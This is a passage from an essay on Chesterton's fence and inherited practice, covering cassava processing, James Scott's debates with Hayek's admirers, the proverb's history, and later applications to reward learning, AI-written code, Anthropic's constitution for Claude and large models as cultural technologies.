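Henrich also wrongly lists paralysis of the legs among the illnesses that emerge gradually. Konzo, the paralysis that bitter cassava causes in parts of Africa, begins abruptly and is permanent. Nzwalo and Cliff (2011), in *Konzo*, link it to insufficiently processed roots and a low-protein diet, which tend to coincide when food is scarce. The illnesses that do develop slowly include goitre, in people who also lack iodine, and a disorder that can damage sight, hearing and gait. The review *Plant cyanogenic glycosides* links that disorder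 to continually eating badly processed cassava.

Diet can make the danger harder to spot. *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC* describes three outbreaks where people of the same ethnic group who lived five kilometres away but ate more fish or meat had almost no konzo. A mother with plenty of fish might skip a step, see no paralysis and teach the shortcut to her daughters, who might not learn of the danger until a bad drought.

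People also skip the processing even when they know it is necessary. Hans Rosling, a Swedish doctor working in Mozambique in 1981, traced an outbreak of paralysis to cassava that people had eaten straight from the fields. In his account, quoted in a reader's comment on Mercier and Morin's post, everyone knew that it needed three days of processing. But the harvest had failed and the government was paying record prices for processed cassava, so poor farmers sold all they had and came home too hungry to wait.

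John Stuart Mill called a tradition that people follow without knowing why "a dead dogma, not a living truth", and the University of Notre Dame raises this as an objection to Henrich. The objection works well against inherited opinions, but a cook can make safe bread without knowing about cyanide, and only someone who wants to change the recipe needs to know. Dufour and her colleagues found out by measuring the cyanide left after each stage, which required a laboratory and a suspicion that there was poison to look for. Without these, a reformer would do better to follow Burke and trust the practice's long record than to rely on the reasons people give for it.

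### Is Scott a conservative?

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017) calls *Seeing Like a State* the book Chesterton would have written if he had gone into economic history. Scott's sympathies were on the left. He described himself as a "crude Marxist, with the emphasis on 'crude'". In the book he acknowledged a debt to anarchist writers such as Kropotkin and Proudhon, who held that people can create order by cooperating without anyone in command, but he denied making an anarchist case against the state.

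Scott also avoided the word "traditional", because local practice can change fast. Explorers in nineteenth-century West Africa met people whose staple was maize, an American crop. These people had probably been growing it for no more than two generations, but they already had rituals and myths about the maize goddess who gave them the first kernels. Anyone who followed Burke's principle of prescription and judged the practice by its apparent age would have given it far too much credit.

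The economist Brad DeLong argued in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999) that the main claims about planners and local knowledge in Scott's book were Hayek's, and he thought Scott was avoiding that connection. Scott mentioned Hayek a few times but gave readers no real guide to his older argument, and he cited Burke only as an apologist for power, privilege and property. DeLong, a social democrat, suspected that Scott feared being taken for a right-wing libertarian.

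Scott had also kept his distance from Hayek because he thought large markets flatten local knowledge too. Farrell (2010), in *Scott versus Hayek*, quotes him on the Chicago grain trade, where merchants had to sort a great variety of crops into two or three grades before they could ship them in bulk. DeLong considered the claim unproven. He saw metis throughout modern capitalism, from the cashier's flick of the wrist at the scanner to the airline pilot's feel for a 747, and expected firms that ignored their workers' skills to lose business to firms that valued them.

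*Markets and Metis* (2024) identifies a difference that DeLong's charge overlooks. Hayek's shipper knows a fact he could state in a sentence, that a steamer is sailing half empty, while Scott's harbour pilot knows how to do something. Prices help the shipper act on what he knows, but competition may put a skilled craftsman out of work, and his skill can then disappear. This difference is a good reason to say that Scott was not simply repeating Hayek, though Scott could have explained it to his readers.

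In September 2010, Scott discussed the book with DeLong and others in Cato Unbound, an online journal of the libertarian Cato Institute. In that exchange, collected in *About this Issue*, the technology writer Timothy B. Lee placed the book "squarely within the Hayekian intellectual tradition". Scott replied that he was no Hayek scholar, and he did not discuss what he owed to Hayek. He found the Hayekian case strong for small producers in competitive markets, but argued that rich firms buy influence over the rules and that great inequality makes free contract a sham. In his example, someone in India who sells a kidney to buy food has chosen freely only in the strictest sense.

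The political theorist Jacob Levy, an admirer of both men, had objected that markets and states exert different kinds of pressure. A high price may tempt a landowner to sell, but the Union Army took land from American Indians by force. Scott treated coercion as mostly a matter of degree, and said that libertarians might aim for institutions "more like languages and less like markets", since speakers share a grammar that no academy can impose. He distrusted planners, as the conservatives did, but did not share their respect for property and rank.

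### When local practice is wrong

Long before Edward Jenner's vaccine of 1798, healers in India, China and the Middle East gave people a mild case of smallpox by scratching matter from old sores into their skin. Scott presents this as a triumph of metis, because it worked even though nobody knew why. It killed 1 to 3 percent of recipients, far fewer than the one or two in six who died in an epidemic, but vaccination killed only about one in a thousand. Rejecting the vaccine because of the old method's record would have led to many more deaths. Scott does not make that argument, and he says plainly that he is not arguing for traditional medicine over modern research.

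Local practice can be cruel as well as mistaken. In the Cato Unbound exchange, DeLong described how the emperor Justinian tried in 542 to stop great landlords from hiring away his soldiers as private thugs. The landlords' tenants were not free just because Justinian could not see what happened on the estates. One tenant, Anoup, begged his landlord for mercy as his "wretched slave", though he was not legally a slave. DeLong answered "perhaps" and "sometimes" to the claim that local arrangements protect people from the state.

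Scott agreed, replying that local practices often include oppression and that legibility is neither good nor bad in itself. When France replaced its medieval estates with equal citizenship, it freed many people but also made them available for Napoleon's armies. Governments need lists of people and addresses to trace epidemics or pay disability benefits, and the police can use the same lists to watch political opponents.

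For this reason, Scott did not blame legibility alone for the worst state schemes. He thought that a full disaster required four conditions together:

1. The state has simplified society enough to manage it from the centre.
2. Its planners hold a high-modernist faith in their design.
3. An authoritarian government is willing to impose the design by force.
4. War, revolution or economic collapse, or sometimes colonial rule, has left society too weak to resist.

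Scott thought that high modernism could even encourage useful reform where planners had to negotiate with organised citizens, but in Tanzania they did not negotiate. Between 1973 and 1976, Julius Nyerere's government moved some five million rural people into planned villages, often on poor soil and too far from their fields for them to guard their crops against pests. The scheme did less harm than it might have because the state was fairly weak and many farmers complied slowly or left. Chesterton would have relied on the planners' understanding to protect these farmers, but what protection they had came from being able to leave without first explaining why.

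## How did the passage become a proverb, and how did these ideas reach AI?

By 2017, when Slate Star Codex compared Scott with Chesterton, people had been quoting the fence for decades, often as a single sentence that does not appear in *The Thing*. John F. Kennedy wrote that sentence in a notebook in 1945 and credited Chesterton. It is a warning never to remove a fence before learning "the reason why it was put up". *Bartlett's Familiar Quotations* records the sentence on Kennedy's authority. The Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Taking a Fence Down* traces it to the 1929 passage and complains that the Bartlett's entry reflects no research. It is unclear whether Kennedy shortened the passage himself or found it already shortened.

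By 1962 Kennedy was crediting the idea to Robert Frost instead. At the Economic Club of New York that December, a questioner asked why the United States gave aid to foreign governments when it could back private American firms with credit guarantees. Kennedy said he would like to cut out foreign aid, which was unpopular, but was reminded of "Mr. Robert Frost's motto" about fences. He may have been thinking of Frost's poem "Mending Wall" (1914), whose speaker says that before building a wall he would ask what he was "walling in or walling out", whereas Chesterton's question is for someone who wants to remove a fence. Kennedy then defended aid without saying why it had been started. He argued that it was keeping South Korea and several other countries from collapse.

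The short sentence keeps Chesterton's prohibition but omits the permission that follows it, so a reader who knows only that sentence could easily take it as advice to leave fences alone. It also covers only why somebody put the fence up, whereas Chesterton moved between the fence's origin and its use. Even the Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives almost the same sentence as his remark about fences.

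The proverb also leaves out the household, although some writers have put it back. The Deseret News column *preserve or abandon tradition* (January 2012) quotes the short sentence against "novel definitions of 'family'". It grants that age alone proves nothing and that we are well rid of slavery, but argues that a practice which has flourished for many centuries deserves long thought before anyone drops it. This argument is much closer to Burke than to the quoted sentence, because it rests on the practice's record and doesn't assume that someone deliberately set the practice up.

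### The name and its uses

Megan McArdle, a libertarian journalist who blogged as Jane Galt, brought the full passage into the American argument over same-sex marriage in 2005. *Gay marriage* (2005), another blogger's post of 4 April, preserves a long extract. Supporters of reform often said that letting gay couples marry would not change their own decision to marry. McArdle replied that they might not be the marginal case, the person close enough to undecided for a small change to matter. *How Had I Not Read This Before?* (2005) objected that her comparisons, which included income tax and welfare benefits, all involved people with a direct financial reason to change their behaviour. The objection is a good one, because letting gay couples marry gives other people no such reason to stay single.

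McArdle's use of Chesterton holds up better than her economics, because she saw that his argument needed support. She warned that it could turn into a rule against all reform. Her version also did not depend on someone having built an institution for a reason. She wrote that institutions have been through something like evolution and "have been selected for a certain amount of fitness", which is Hayek's argument in biological terms. She then considered features that were never selected for. Architects call the space beside an arch a spandrel, and biologists borrowed the word for a by-product that serves no purpose. McArdle argued that removing a spandrel might still bring down the building.

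This partly answers the worry that an undesigned institution may be pointless, much as Burke's argument that other things grow up around an old institution did. It is a reason to check whether anything is attached to the institution, but not to assume that something always is. Marriage was also an odd case for Chesterton's fence, because the couples who wanted to marry could generally say what marriage was for, and they wanted to enter the institution rather than abolish it.

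The extract from McArdle does not use the name "Chesterton's fence", and it is uncertain who coined it. An undated Patheos blog post, *Chesterton's fence*, uses the name as its title and includes a question for readers about where else the principle might apply. The name may have been in use by mid-2014. The revision history of *Chesterton's Fence*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, includes a footnote citing the Chesterton society's page about the short sentence, with an access date of 21 June 2014. The footnote does not show when the entry was created or given its title.

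Once the rule had a name, people could apply it to many kinds of decisions. Miller's Book Review notes that the economist Russ Roberts uses it in *Wild Problems* for the choice of whom to marry, and that the advice site Farnam Street uses it to criticise new managers who reorganise a company before learning why it was arranged as it was. Wikipedia's essay on Chesterton's fence recommends it to the encyclopedia's editors, who can follow it more easily than most people because every page has a record of who changed what, often with a reason.

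LessWrong and its sister site for AI safety research, the Alignment Forum, share a wiki entry on the fence. An earlier version told readers not to get rid of "institutions and norms" until they understood why these had existed. Zarncke and Bloom's *Chesterton's fence* gives the later wording, that nobody should make reforms until they understand "the reasoning behind the existing state of affairs". This covers far more than institutions, and it assumes that there was some reasoning. Taken literally, it would forbid ever changing Hayek's footpath, because no reasoning lies behind the path. Directly below that wording, though, the entry quotes Chesterton's permission to destroy the fence.

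Economists have made the rule more exact. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) argues that an economist reforming the procedures institutions use to allocate places and resources should alter only what is "clearly broken" by the standard of the stakeholders' own objectives. Its examples are the US Army's 2020 reform of how it assigns officers to branches and the rationing of medical resources during the COVID-19 pandemic. The paper credits both Chesterton and Burke, but its rule is mostly Burke's idea of repairing the faulty part. Chesterton would let a reformer remove a fence that worked perfectly if the reformer had found out that its purpose was bad.

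### Fences that people keep rebuilding

The blogger Fred Clark had a mentor who liked to cite the fence as the guiding principle of conservatism. In *Chesterton's Fence and Frost's Wall*, on Patheos, Clark complains that however well a reformer explains why somebody built the fence, his conservative friends still refuse permission to remove it. He also thinks Chesterton had to choose a fence for his example, because nobody wonders what a bridge or a well is for. A fence, he argues, keeps somebody in or out, and the person on the wrong side may understand its purpose perfectly.

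His more original objection is that a fence lasts only while people keep mending it, a point Clark makes as someone who had built a long stone retaining wall in his back yard. A reformer can therefore propose that the owners stop rebuilding the fence, rather than that anyone destroy it. On this view, every old fence is "perpetually an innovation", and the burden of proof falls on those who maintain it.

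Clark finds this in "Mending Wall", where two neighbours meet each spring to put back the stones that fell over the winter. The speaker sees no need for a wall where there are no cows, but the neighbour only repeats his father's saying that good fences make good neighbours. The neighbour is a fair picture of someone who cannot give a reason, but the poem is less one-sided than Clark suggests, since the speaker is the one who calls him out to do the repairs. Readers have also taken the saying for Frost's own advice. Scalia (2025), in *“Mending Wall” and the Defense of Tradition*, recalls that his father, Justice Antonin Scalia, quoted it that way in a Supreme Court opinion on the separation of powers.

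Chesterton used his white post to make the point that things decay. Clark adds that upkeep takes resources, and that the people who provide them are entitled to ask why. But stopping upkeep can do as much harm as demolition. A village that stops repairing its sea wall will flood just as surely as one that knocks it down, so the villagers need to know what the wall does before they do either.

### Inferring what people want from what they leave alone

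A household robot would often encounter things that, like Chesterton's fence, are there for reasons it hasn't been told. Its owner might ask it to fetch something from across a room without thinking to add that it shouldn't knock over the vase on the way. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed, in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, that the robot could infer this from the room. If the owner has been walking around the room for a long time and the vase is still intact, she has probably been taking care to avoid it, since vases break easily and don't mend themselves.

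The method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, starts from the state in which the robot finds the world. For each thing Alice might care about, it simulates how she would have behaved and adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have ended in that state. The best guess at what she wants is the candidate that makes that state most probable.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone who didn't care about the vase would break it on one crossing in ten, and someone who did care would never break it. After one crossing, an intact vase gives the robot little evidence that Alice cares, since a careless person would also have left it whole nine times out of ten. After twenty crossings, a careless person would have had only about a 12 percent chance of leaving it whole, so an intact vase is about eight times as likely if Alice cares as if she doesn't.

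Shah and colleagues were building on earlier research into how machines can learn a person's goals by watching the person act, not on Chesterton, though their method resembles his argument. It also resembles Burke's, since the evidence grows stronger the longer people have lived with a thing and left it alone. Alice never has to explain herself, which avoids the problem that people often cannot say why they do what they do.

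The robot needs to know how the world works. If it did not know that dust settles by itself, it might conclude that Alice wanted a dusty vase. If it arrived the day before she moved house, it might conclude that she liked living among cardboard boxes. More seriously, it could infer that people wanted the carbon dioxide they have put into the atmosphere. The method assumes that people have been shaping the world to suit themselves, so the robot can mistake an unwanted by-product for a goal.

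It also assumes a single person, while the real world has billions of people who want different things and have very unequal power to get them. A machine that inspected a slave port in 1790 would find it carefully arranged and would learn mainly what the traders wanted. This is Wollstonecraft's objection to Burke, and it applies equally here.

Shah did not intend a machine to adopt the inferred preferences as its whole purpose. A machine that did so would mostly leave everything as it was, unless it could also tell which parts of the world were people's mistakes. He expected a year of recording people's behaviour to reveal more than looking at what they had left behind at the end of that year.

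### Code that nobody had a reason for

Programmers took to Chesterton's fence because so much of their work involves old, undocumented code. A strange line may be a leftover, or it may prevent a repeat of a failure that happened once, years ago. Unlike Chesterton's reformer, a programmer working on a well-tested program can delete the line in a separate copy, run the tests and see what breaks. A mistake wastes only a few minutes, so there is much less need to understand the line first. But this reveals only the failures that the tests check for, and tests tend to miss a failure that happens once in ten years.

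Some programmers reported in 2025 and 2026 that code written by AI undermines the rule in a new way, because a given line may never have had a reason. Suppose a model writes a function that tries a failed connection three times before giving up. Somebody asked for the program, but perhaps nobody decided that it should retry, or how many times. The model may have produced the line because similar programs often contain one. The line would then be rather like a custom in Hayek's account, which people copied from successful neighbours without knowing which parts mattered.

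Programmers have also described the opposite problem. An AI agent that finds pointless code may preserve it and work around it because it cannot tell why the code is there. This follows the short form of the proverb, but unneeded code builds up in the program. These reports come from programmers' own projects and do not establish how common either problem is. People have also always pasted in code they did not understand, but other programmers can at least ask a colleague who did so, and the colleague may remember.

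### Inheritance in Claude's constitution

In 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its AI model, Claude, setting out the character and conduct the company hopes Claude will have. The constitution describes Claude as a newcomer to a large and complex world that it will often fail to understand. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to act with "respect for what it inherits and cannot replace", and to take care not to break or override such things casually.

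Most of this resembles Burke's thinking, which also started from how little any one person understands. The words "cannot replace" recall his warning that pulling down is far quicker than building. But Burke was addressing people who had grown up with the customs he defended. A newcomer has less right to remake a place, and also has fewer of the habits that Burke relied on to guide people when reasoning failed.

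Anthropic's constitution mostly explains the reasons for what it asks of Claude, in the hope that Claude will understand and agree, whereas Burke thought a prejudice worked better when people didn't argue it afresh each time. Anthropic is closer to Burke in its short list of things that Claude must never do, however persuasive the argument for doing them. These limits are meant to hold in an emergency, much as Burke thought a prejudice would. The constitution also doesn't treat an institution's age as a sufficient reason to keep it. Anthropic wants Claude to help people improve the ways they govern themselves, and says that the aim is not just to preserve the status quo. The constitution describes what Anthropic wants, which may differ from how Claude acts.

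### Models as summaries of what people know

Henry Farrell, the political scientist who had compared Scott with Hayek in 2010, later applied both men's ideas to AI. In *The Economist* in 2023, he and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued that large language models are like markets and bureaucracies because all three turn more knowledge than any person could hold into something simple enough to use. They drew on Hayek's account of markets, in which manufacturers need only the price of tin, and Scott's account of bureaucracies, in which officials reduce a forest or a village to a few categories.

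They developed the argument with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies*, published in *Science* in 2025. In their view, a large model should be understood mainly as a new way for people to use what others have written and made, as print and libraries were, rather than as an intelligent agent. A reader can accept the comparison and still see a model as an agent, since a model that summarises a culture can also be set to work on a task and act on the results.

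The comparison with Hayek is looser than the one with Scott. A price changes when somebody who knows about a shortage buys or sells, and the new price rewards other people for responding. A model learns from people's records, and nobody has to risk anything on its output. It is more like Scott's officials, because what it can learn depends heavily on what people have recorded. A model trained only on Tukanoan cooks' explanations of their bread would learn that the two-day wait improves the taste. Models can learn about the cyanide because Dufour and her colleagues measured it and published the figures.
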